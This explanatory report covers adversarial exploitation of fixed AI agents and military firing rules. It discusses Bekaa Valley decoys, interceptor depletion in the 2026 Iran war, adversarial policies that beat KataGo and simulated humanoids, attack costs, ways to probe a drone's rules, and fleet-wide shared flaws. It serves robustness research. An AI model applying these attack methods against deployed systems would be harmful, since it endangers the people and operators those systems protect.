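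Clary says the attack destroyed 17 of 19 batteries in ten minutes. *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), which draws on interviews with the Israeli air commander, David Ivry, reports that it destroyed all 19 within two hours. Neither source reports any Israeli aircraft lost in the strike. The Israelis also shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over the following days.

When the Israeli strike force took off, Syrian commanders ordered their own fighters home. Ivry believes they did so to create a zone in which their batteries could fire at anything in the air. Under such a rule, crews can avoid shooting down friendly aircraft without having to identify each target. But they will also fire at anything that resembles an aircraft, which may explain why the Syrian crews were so easily drawn into firing.

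Besides the decoys, Israel had better aircraft and missiles, jamming that cut Syrian pilots off from the ground controllers who directed them, and more than a year of rehearsal. According to Clary, Syria and the Palestinian forces reacted to the first five Israeli exercises near the border, then largely stopped reacting, and the ninth was the invasion. Israel's success also did not depend entirely on the batteries staying in place. It had studied the others for a year, but five had only just arrived in the valley. Drones spotted those five a day before the strike, and by Ivry's account Israel destroyed them as well. Ivry attributed the lack of Israeli losses mainly to luck.

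Syria only partly corrected its tactics. Two weeks later it moved more missiles into Lebanon, hid them in villages and shot down an Israeli F-4 in an ambush. But the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) found that the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons rather than how they had used them, and that their pilots still trained in the rigid tactics that had failed in 1982.

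Lambeth explains that in the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces used surprise and deception to get Iraqi batteries to switch on their radars, then fired more than 500 radar-homing missiles in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 percent. The same method found few targets in 1999, because Serbian crews scattered their batteries, moved them frequently and used their radars sparingly. This also made the batteries less effective, since a battery with its radar off has trouble hitting anything. After the F-117 was shot down, Serbian ground fire brought down no manned NATO aircraft in all of April. But NATO had to keep assigning aircraft to a threat that it could not find.

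### Exhausting a known rule

The war between Iran and the United States, Israel and their Gulf partners, which began on 28 February 2026, shows what happens when a defender applies a sensible firing rule many times. Defenders commonly fire two or three interceptors at each incoming missile, as Fortune (2026) reported on the first day. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, and the chances are independent, then the probability that at least one of n interceptors hits is:

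P = 1 − (1 − 0.8)ⁿ

One interceptor stops a missile 80 percent of the time, two stop it 96 percent of the time and three stop it 99.2 percent of the time. Against 100 missiles, firing two interceptors at each instead of one would cut the expected number that get through from 20 to 4. But a stock of 1,000 interceptors would then be enough for only 500 missiles instead of 1,000, and at three each it would be enough for 333.

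The real ratio was sometimes much worse. RUSI, a British defense think tank, described firing 10 or 11 interceptors at one missile, and eight Patriot interceptors at one drone, as unsustainable. At eight per drone, the same thousand interceptors would last for 125 drones. RUSI linked the falling efficiency to damage Iran had done to at least a dozen radars and satellite terminals. Such damage also undermines the calculation above, because interceptors that depend on the same faulty radar may all miss.

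Manufacturers could not replace the interceptors quickly. SpaceWar put annual production at 96 for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, while American forces had fired about 150 in the 12-day war of June 2025 alone. The Jerusalem Post cited estimates by JINSA, an American think tank, that the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait might have used about three quarters of their Patriot interceptors and Bahrain 87 percent. ABC News reported a think tank's estimate that the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by about 65 percent from the start of the war to late July (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

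Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, describes Iran attacking with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles as American interceptor stocks ran down. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the remaining stocks at under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors. "Overwhelm" may be too strong, because CSIS also found that the defenses had stopped most attacks, and that those that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing the coalition's operations.

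It is also unclear how much Iran planned around the firing rule. The rule was public, and an attacker who knows it can estimate how many cheap drones would use up a battery's interceptors. But a large enough attack would deplete the stock even if Iran had not known the rule. Limited production, the previous year's war and damaged radars are all plausible explanations for the shortage.

For the same reason, making the rule less predictable would not have helped much. A battery that randomly fired one, two or three interceptors with equal probability would still use two per target on average. The defender has to use fewer interceptors, find cheaper ones or, as an analyst quoted by SpaceWar urged, destroy the launchers.

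Using fewer interceptors means letting some weapons through. The New Arab reported that a long campaign would force defenders to reserve interceptors for attacks on cities and critical infrastructure. In *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, Crissy (2026) discussed with a former Israeli general how interception policy might change. A stricter rule about when to fire saves interceptors, but an attacker who learns the rule also learns which places the defender will not protect. The attacker could then hit those places cheaply, or aim decoys at a city to draw interceptors.

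Heavy fire can also cause mistakes. On 1 March, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. The Jerusalem Post's report links the incident to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, interceptors and incoming weapons.

### When the rule is in software

Software follows rules more consistently than people do. North Vietnamese missile crews were supposed to fire three missiles at each target, but according to the Soviet report, they did so in only one of 24 engagements on 26 December 1972 and usually fired two. They probably shot down fewer bombers as a result. By the report's count, they shot down four bombers in five three-missile engagements over the whole campaign, and 23 in 99 two-missile engagements, although five cases are too few to establish the difference. An automated battery following this rule would have fired three missiles each time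 and might have shot down more bombers, but an enemy who knew the rule could have calculated exactly how many decoys would empty its launchers.

A program with a fixed threshold would have responded to Israel's ninth exercise before the Bekaa battle just as it had to the first, because repeated false alarms would not have dulled its reactions. But during the battle, the same consistency would have kept it firing at anything that met its definition of an aircraft, whereas a suspicious crew might have held back after the first few decoys.

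Software also applies the same rule to every unit. Strategic Air Command did nearly the same without software in 1972, when one headquarters set the tactics for the whole bomber force, so a North Vietnamese team could study B-52s in the south and use what it learned to defend Hanoi. When many drones carry the same program, an enemy may be able to practice against one and use what it learns against the others. The crews of different batteries, by contrast, have their own habits, and some will ignore instructions that seem foolish.

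Finally, an ordinary control program cannot detect that an enemy is studying it. The B-52 crews could see that the enemy had learned their routes, and their complaints eventually reached people who could change the routes. A depot drone that a goat has lured away five nights in a row may record every incident, but the record is useful only if a person or another program looks for the pattern. People can miss the signs too. Clary suggests that by June 1982 the Syrians had seen slow Israeli drones overhead for so long that they took little interest in them.

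## How can a weaker opponent learn to beat a fixed AI agent?

An attacker can train a learning program against a software agent that never changes its policy. The program plays the agent repeatedly and keeps whatever works. This automates the work of the North Vietnamese officers who studied B-52s, who had to spot the bombers' habits themselves. The resulting *adversarial policy* is trained to beat one opponent by provoking its mistakes and doesn't have to play well in general. Researchers have trained adversarial policies that beat a Go program far stronger than any human player, though these policies lose to human beginners.

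### Learning against a frozen opponent

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. This is difficult when two programs learn at once, because each keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. If one of them, the *victim*, stops learning, this difficulty disappears, because the other program, the *attacker*, can treat the victim as part of the environment.

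Suppose an intruder obtains the depot drone's software and runs it in a simulator. An attacking program moves a simulated intruder, the drone's software responds, and the simulator calculates where both end up. The attacking program scores a point whenever the simulated intruder reaches the supplies. If the simulator includes goats, the program may find by chance that the drone follows them, without anyone having programmed that in, and then use them to lure the drone away every time.

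The mathematics is short. Let s be the current situation, a the attacker's action and b the victim's action, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s′ comes next. If the victim chooses b with fixed probability π(b | s), the attacker faces this rule:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left side of the formula, so the two-player game has become a single-player problem that ordinary learning methods can handle. The attacker doesn't need to know π, because it can try actions and observe what happens. The victim's policy doesn't have to be deterministic either, as long as its probabilities stay the same.

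Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Adversarial Policies*. They argued that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers usually validate a safety-critical system and then stop changing it. The American directive's rule on retesting changed systems gives engineers another reason to leave a validated system unchanged.

### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent who has found the best reply to it. Take a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ, and let V be the best average score that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. Then:

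exploitability(π) = V − min over σ of u(π, σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, V is 0, because a player who picks each throw a third of the time breaks even against anyone. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker who tries each throw for long enough will find that rock averages 0 points, scissors −0.25 and paper 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The best reply is therefore to play paper every time, which makes the victim's exploitability 0.25.

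The attacker's own policy is much more exploitable. It always plays paper, so anyone who notices can win every round with scissors, which makes its exploitability 1. It still beats this victim because the victim never adapts.

In a game as large as Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, nobody can calculate the best reply to a fixed agent. But if researchers manage to train an attacker, its results set a minimum for how exploitable the victim is. A failed search for an attacker proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded.

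### Humanoids that fall over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another team had trained through *self-play*, in which agents learn by playing against current or past versions of each other. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner from learning any further and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only at the end of each game, for winning.

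The runner's normal opponent stopped it in 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 percent. The blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

The contorted position worked because training had selected it to disrupt this particular runner. Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner reliably. In tests, a blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all each won less than 1 percent of games.

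In another test, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78 percent of games instead of 47 percent, but it won 99 percent of games against the adversarial blocker. This is strong evidence that the attack worked through what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it.

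The method's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In a sumo game, a player who falls loses, so the attacker could not lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. The attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two other victims, less than ordinary trained opponents did. The method did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the attacker could manipulate fewer of the victim's observations, although four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

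The researchers then retrained the runner against its attacker, whose win rate dropped from 87 percent to about 10 percent. But the retrained runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A version trained against both opponents kept more of that ability. When the researchers trained new attackers from scratch against the two retrained runners, these attackers won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. They lay down and tripped the runner, so the retraining had at least removed the easiest way to win.

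### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids moved less skillfully than people, which might have been why they were vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then improves on these by searching through possible continuations. The researchers estimate that it plays better than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions per move.

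The attackers could not see the weights of KataGo's network, but they could give it any position and read its output. Their program used that output to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. It trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to the strongest one.

The first attack led KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker set up positions in which KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. This attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. The fix also weakened KataGo slightly, because in some positions passing is the best move and the patched program had to sacrifice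 stones instead.

Training a new attacker against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The new attacker also beat the original program, winning 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. A perfect player wins at least half its games if both sides play each color equally often, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 on a scale that ends at 0.5. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker earned a novice's ranking after playing over 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

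#### How the trick works

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks as good as dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
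3. The attacker fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker started on the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that someone with a few months of experience might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

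David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the information keeps circling, so the network may count the same points several times and rate the group as very safe. The researchers found some support for this when they broke a ring by changing the color of a single stone. The score and the best next moves stayed almost the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

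#### Other programs and human players

The trained attacker also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker still planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People did better. A strong Go player on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer assistance against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public server. The same player won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional win. Other people have since used the trick against several top programs. An enemy who finds such a flaw by computer may therefore be able to teach soldiers to exploit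 it without one.

### Three defenses and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings under attack as the starting point for a small share of its training games, initially 0.08 percent. Within months, the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved program.

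In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense along with two others. For iterated adversarial training, they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.

The last defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining small patches and might therefore struggle with a ring that spans many of them. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professional players.

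None of the defenses withstood a newly trained attacker. The table gives the win rates and the number of positions the defending program searched per move.

| Defense | Attack that followed | Positions searched | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same defense, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
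| Same defense, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defense with new attacks added, May 2024 version | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

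All but one of these attacks use a ring. The rings vary in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. The defended programs evidently learned to handle the particular rings in their training but not rings in general. The exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

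The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the ring attack that beat the December 2023 version 65 percent of the time won 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defense won 4 percent when the program searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. A defender with enough time to search may therefore be fairly safe from some of these attacks, but an automated gun facing an incoming missile would not have that time.

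Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack is easy. A system can therefore look secure when tested against an old attack even though it is not. A proper test requires freezing the updated system and training a new attacker against it.

### Evidence since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They tested it by having the original attacker play from 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker won 70 percent of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 24 percent against the combined network. This is a large improvement, but the test was the easier kind, because the attacker had never trained against the combined network.

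The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is evidence of better average play, but the vision transformer in the earlier experiment also had better average play and still lost 78 percent of its games. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the areas where Go programs still struggle.

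Experiments with other games gave mostly similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Street Fighter that were trained by several methods, some of which used a population of opponents. Those methods generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but newly trained attackers eventually won more than half of their games against every agent. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

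*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a fixed agent in a cooperative cooking game earned 240 points when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with a partner found by a method designed to rule out simple sabotage. An agent can therefore fail badly with an unfamiliar teammate as well as with an opponent.

Self-play can make an agent much less exploitable, at least in a game small enough for the agent to explore most situations. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested this in a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training attackers against an agent at different stages of its self-play. The attackers earned about 1 point per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones.

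For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) compares ways of training a defender to resist malicious inputs. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacking model kept learning alongside them, while fixed attackers produced weaker defenders. This fits the Go results, in which a program trained against a fixed attack learned to stop that attack but few others. But the defenders in the nine-round Go experiment also trained against attackers that kept improving, and a new attacker still beat the final defender.

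None of these agents controlled a weapon. The closest work to a military task is *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which warns that self-play tends to fit an agent to one opponent and make it forget how to beat earlier ones. A common remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents and practice most against the difficult ones. Real drones could be harder to exploit than Go programs because an attacker can't arrange the physical world as precisely as stones on a board. But a drone's cameras take in far more than the 361 points of a Go board, which leaves more room for unexpected inputs that could help the attacker.

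### Why skill does not bring robustness

A program can have a high win rate and still be easy to exploit, because its win rate averages over the situations that normal opponents produce, while exploitability depends on those that the most damaging possible opponent would produce. Suppose a program always loses from a type of position that comes up in one normal game out of 100,000. Fixing the flaw would raise its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little for any ordinary tournament to detect. But an attacker who can bring about that position in every game will always beat the program.

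Self-play makes such flaws hard to find because both players share them. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither copy spends a hundred moves surrounding it, so the ring is never captured and training doesn't correct the rating. Idealized forms of self-play converge in theory on a policy that nobody can exploit, but actual training stops long before the program has encountered every important kind of position. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the ring problem, since changing the type of network did not remove it.

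Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though. The convolutional network that lost 70 percent of games in the experiment by Ju and colleagues had learned from a million games between strong human players. Rings are rare in human games too, so this network may have failed because it had seen few of them, just as a depot drone trained on summer images might chase a snow-covered fence post.

A particular trap can work better against a more skilled agent. Partway through training, the attacker trained against KataGo won consistently against strong versions of the program that played without search, but its win rate against an early, much weaker version was falling. Wang and colleagues think the weaker version was making many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these saved it by chance. Similarly, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes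 programs for a card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain.

A commander choosing between two drones therefore can't rely on their records against ordinary opponents, because the drone with the better record may be the easier one to defeat for an enemy who has studied it.

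### Would random play have helped?

Randomness alone did not protect these victims. The humanoid agents already had stochastic policies, and KataGo also draws its moves from a probability distribution, but the attackers learned to beat the whole distribution.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1 and can reduce it to 0 by choosing at random, because the player's only mistake is how often they choose each move. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so there is always a deterministic policy that guarantees the best possible result. KataGo lost because it misjudged rings of stones, and choosing at random among moves that don't address the danger wouldn't save a ring.

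With enough randomness, KataGo would occasionally play the right move by luck. If it had ten chances to save a ring and a 1 percent chance of picking a saving move each time, it would save the ring in about 10 percent of games (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To do much better, it would have to play moves it rates as poor far more often, and most of those really are poor.

Being harder to predict helped KataGo a little. Wang and colleagues examined ten games the attacker lost and found four in which it could have captured the ring but let it escape. In some of these, the attacker wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, because it modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the researchers gave the attacker a more accurate model, it found the right move. But the human player won without any such model. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a player can adjust to whatever the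 program does.

The depot drone has both kinds of weakness. Randomizing its route and timing would stop the intruder from relying on a twelve-minute gap at the north corner. But if the recognition software mistakes a goat for a person, the drone will still leave its route to follow the goat.

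## How much contact does an adversary need to find an exploit?

How much contact an adversary needs depends mostly on what kind of access it has. An intruder with a copy of the depot drone's software can simulate a million break-ins without going near the fence or alerting the commander. Without the software, the intruder has to watch the drone from the grass, where they see only a few dozen passes a night, and each goat they send to test the drone may make the guards suspicious.

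### Kinds of access

A captured drone or a stolen file may give the attacker the software, including the *weights*, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output, and so search for damaging inputs directly instead of by trial and error. But if the maker encrypted the weights on a captured drone, the attacker may only be able to show the drone pictures and record its responses.

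Unlimited queries of this kind are still enough to train an adversarial policy. Neither Gleave and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues gave their attackers more access than this. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source system has the same access.

An attacker who only watches real operations sees how the system responds only to situations that happen to arise. With enough recordings, the attacker can train an imitation of the system and attack that instead. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier team used tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect Go to require more. An attacker can also try a few probes, either in person or through a third party, such as a goatherd at the depot. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks through neutral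 agents that take no direct part in the victim's task.

Finally, an attacker with no contact with the target can practice on a similar system and hope that the exploit carries over. The attacker program trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs, but people who learned the ring trick have used it against several, including FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open-source system and use it on a closed one.

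Exploits that people can't understand and adapt may transfer less well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests attacks that slightly alter what a target system observes. Alterations calculated on a substitute system often work poorly on the real target, because the two systems make decisions differently and the alterations fit the substitute too closely. The paper's own method transferred better than most.

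### What the published attacks cost

Gleave and colleagues trained each humanoid attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps that the victims had trained for. But they made five runs against each victim and used the best attacker, so the total per victim was 100 million steps, plus the steps used to search for good training settings.

For Go, researchers usually measure contact in computing power. The table shows the computing power used to train each attacker as a share of that used to train its victim. The figures for the first two attacks come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

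| Attack on KataGo | Share of the victim's training compute |
|---|---|
| Early passing, against the original program without search | 0.13% |
| Ring attack on the original program | 14% |
| "Gift" attack on the December 2023 version | 6% |
| Ninth attacker in the nine-round defense | 26% |
| Separately trained ring attack on the nine-round defense | under 5% |

The early-passing attack took about 91,800 games to train and the original ring attack took 1.01 million, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. Much of the ring attack's training compute brought only a small improvement. Against the patched program searching 4,096 positions per move, the attacker won 65 percent of games after using 4.7 percent as much compute as KataGo's training, 94 percent after 7.6 percent, and 96 percent after the full 14 percent.

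The full attack required the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor widely used in AI research, or about three weeks on a hundred of them. Many governments and companies could afford that. But if each of the attack's million games had been an hour-long encounter with a real opponent, the attack would have taken 115 years. It was practical only because the researchers could run KataGo themselves.

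Newer methods need fewer real encounters. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. The attacking program first uses recorded encounters to learn a "world model", which predicts the next image and score. It then practices, taking four steps inside this model for each real one. Once trained, it can attack without making further test queries to the victim. In a running task, it cut the victim's score to 1.6, while a standard attack with full access to the victim's network left the score at 151.

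This attack changes the pixels the agent receives, which an intruder outside the fence normally can't do. Its use of a world model is more transferable, because an intruder who filmed the drone for a month could try to build a simulator from the footage and train an adversarial policy in it.

### What the public found in OpenAI Five

People can search for exploits too. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, beat the world champions. OpenAI opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April, partly to learn whether creative play could consistently exploit it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and 29 of those teams won a total of 42. The program's official win rate of 99.4 percent counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. The program won 4,075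 of the 4,117 games that people finished, or 99.0 percent.

The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot came after 459 games, just over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team won ten games and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had switched off the bot's learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever worked, and they did, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

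ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat the program ten times in a row. Its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along separate lanes of the map. They killed the computer-controlled soldiers that march toward each base, which kept the program from breaking through the base's protection. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and then run away. They also bought equipment for damaging buildings and quickly destroyed the program's main structure once it was exposed. If the chance of winning each game were 1 in 100, ten straight wins would be all but impossible by luck, although this team was presumably also better than most.

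Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that work on hand-programmed game bots. But he also called the program's scripted parts a clear weakness that further training would not change. These were fixed rules that people had written for decisions such as the order in which the program bought equipment.

OpenAI Five did better than its predecessor, a bot for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that players found three types of exploit in that earlier bot in just over 1,000 games. In one, a player repeatedly lured the bot's soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell.

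The 2019 matches are weaker evidence of OpenAI Five's security than their number suggests. The average team played only 2.3 games, which left little time to learn, though players shared tips online. The public opponents were also people, so the matches don't show how OpenAI Five would have done against an attacker trained for millions of games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its problem with rings before their program did.

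### Ten probes or 194 observations

An adversary can discover a deterministic rule with very few probes. Suppose the drone leaves its loop to inspect anything that comes within a set distance of the fence. The intruder knows only that this distance is a whole number of centimeters from 1 to 1,024, which allows 1,024 possible rules. The intruder tethers a goat 513 centimeters from the fence. If the drone comes, the distance is at least 513, and if it doesn't, the distance is at most 512. Either way, 512 rules remain. Tethering another goat halfway along the remaining range leaves 256, and after ten probes only one is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

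In general, yes-or-no probes that each halve the remaining possibilities can single out one of N rules in log₂ N probes, so a million rules would take only 20. The probes must be chosen well, because an intruder who started with the goat at 1,024 centimeters and moved it one centimeter closer each time might need 1,023.

The calculation also assumes that the true rule is on the intruder's list and that the intruder reads every response correctly. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all ten will be correct only 35 percent of the time. Repeating each probe five times and taking the majority reading raises this to 92 percent, but requires 50 probes.

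Discovering a habit in random behavior takes longer. Suppose the drone now chooses at random whether to turn left or right at the gate on each lap, and the intruder suspects that it favors one side. The intruder wants at most a 5 percent chance of seeing a habit where there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting one if the drone chooses its favorite side 60 percent of the time. The standard formula for the number of observations is:

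n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. At twelve minutes a lap, 194 observations take about 39 hours, or four long nights. If the drone chose its direction only once a night, they would take more than six months. Detecting a weaker preference, such as 55 percent, would take about 783 observations.

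An intruder may not need that much certainty, though. If they know that the drone favors one side 60 percent of the time, but not which side, they can watch 25 laps and guess that it favors the side it chose more often. This guess will be correct about 85 percent of the time. How long they should watch depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

If the drone already uses the best possible probabilities, learning them gives the intruder no further advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each throw with equal odds guarantees the same average result even against an opponent who knows the odds. If both sides of the depot matter equally and the drone turns each way half the time, the intruder will guess right half the time, even after a year of watching.

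Favoring one side 60 percent of the time may even be optimal if the more valuable supplies are there. In that case, the 194 observations would reveal a real preference but not an exploit. Further watching could still help the intruder find other flaws, such as a pattern in the supposedly random draws or a tendency to be distracted by goats.

### Why war allows fewer trials

An army cannot fight a million battles to train an attacker, because encounters in war are few and it may lose an aircraft or a missile battery in each one. The results are also hard to interpret. The two sides disagreed about how many bombers were shot down over Hanoi, so a missile crew that changed its tactics would have had trouble telling whether the change had worked. The enemy may also change tactics between encounters, which makes lessons from earlier encounters less useful.

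But most of the search can take place outside battle. An adversary can run the millions of trials in a simulator and use captured hardware to check the simulator's accuracy. Forces reveal routine behavior during peacetime exercises and patrols, as Syrian radar crews did before the Bekaa battle. If a weapon uses a commercial or open-source recognition program, the adversary may be able to get the same program legally. Officers also start with some idea of what might work, whereas the attacker trained against KataGo began with a random network.

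The adversary then needs real encounters mainly to confirm an exploit, because one that works in a simulator may depend on the simulator's errors. Confirmation can take very few trials. If ordinary break-ins at the depot succeed one time in ten, three successes in a row would happen by luck only one time in a thousand.

### One flaw in every copy

An exploit is more useful if it works on many machines. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) warns that a software flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system, so commanders have to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do if they failed together. Scharre uses "behavioral hacking" to mean tricking a system by exploiting its predictable behavior. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one autonomous weapon could use it against the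 whole fleet, perhaps even to turn the weapons on their own side.

Scharre describes a shared failure that no enemy caused. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Tests had not revealed the problem.

Suppose an army has 100 drones, and a trick has a 5 percent chance of working on any one of them. If the drones have unrelated flaws, it will work on about five, and the army can absorb the loss. If they are identical, the expected number is still five, but there is a 95 percent chance that the trick will work on none and a 5 percent chance that it will work on all 100.

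Identical copies also speed up the enemy's research. If a drone chooses its direction once a night, an enemy who would need six months to study it at one depot needs only two nights if they can watch 100 depots. Spreading probes across depots also makes them harder to notice. Ten goats at one fence look suspicious, but one goat at each of ten depots probably doesn't, unless someone compares the reports.

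### Raising the attacker's cost

Armed forces can limit what an enemy sees in peacetime. They already keep some radar and communication settings, called wartime reserve modes, out of everyday use so that opponents can't record them. The depot drone could fly a simple patrol in peacetime and save its other behavior for war. But reserved behavior gets less practice in realistic conditions, and the F-22 failure shows how a fault can remain hidden until a system enters new conditions. The protection also weakens once the enemy starts to encounter the reserved behavior.

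Using several designs limits the damage from a single exploit. If a fleet had four equally common designs with unrelated flaws, an exploit would defeat only a quarter of it, and the enemy would have to work out which design guarded each depot. But the army would have to test and maintain all four.

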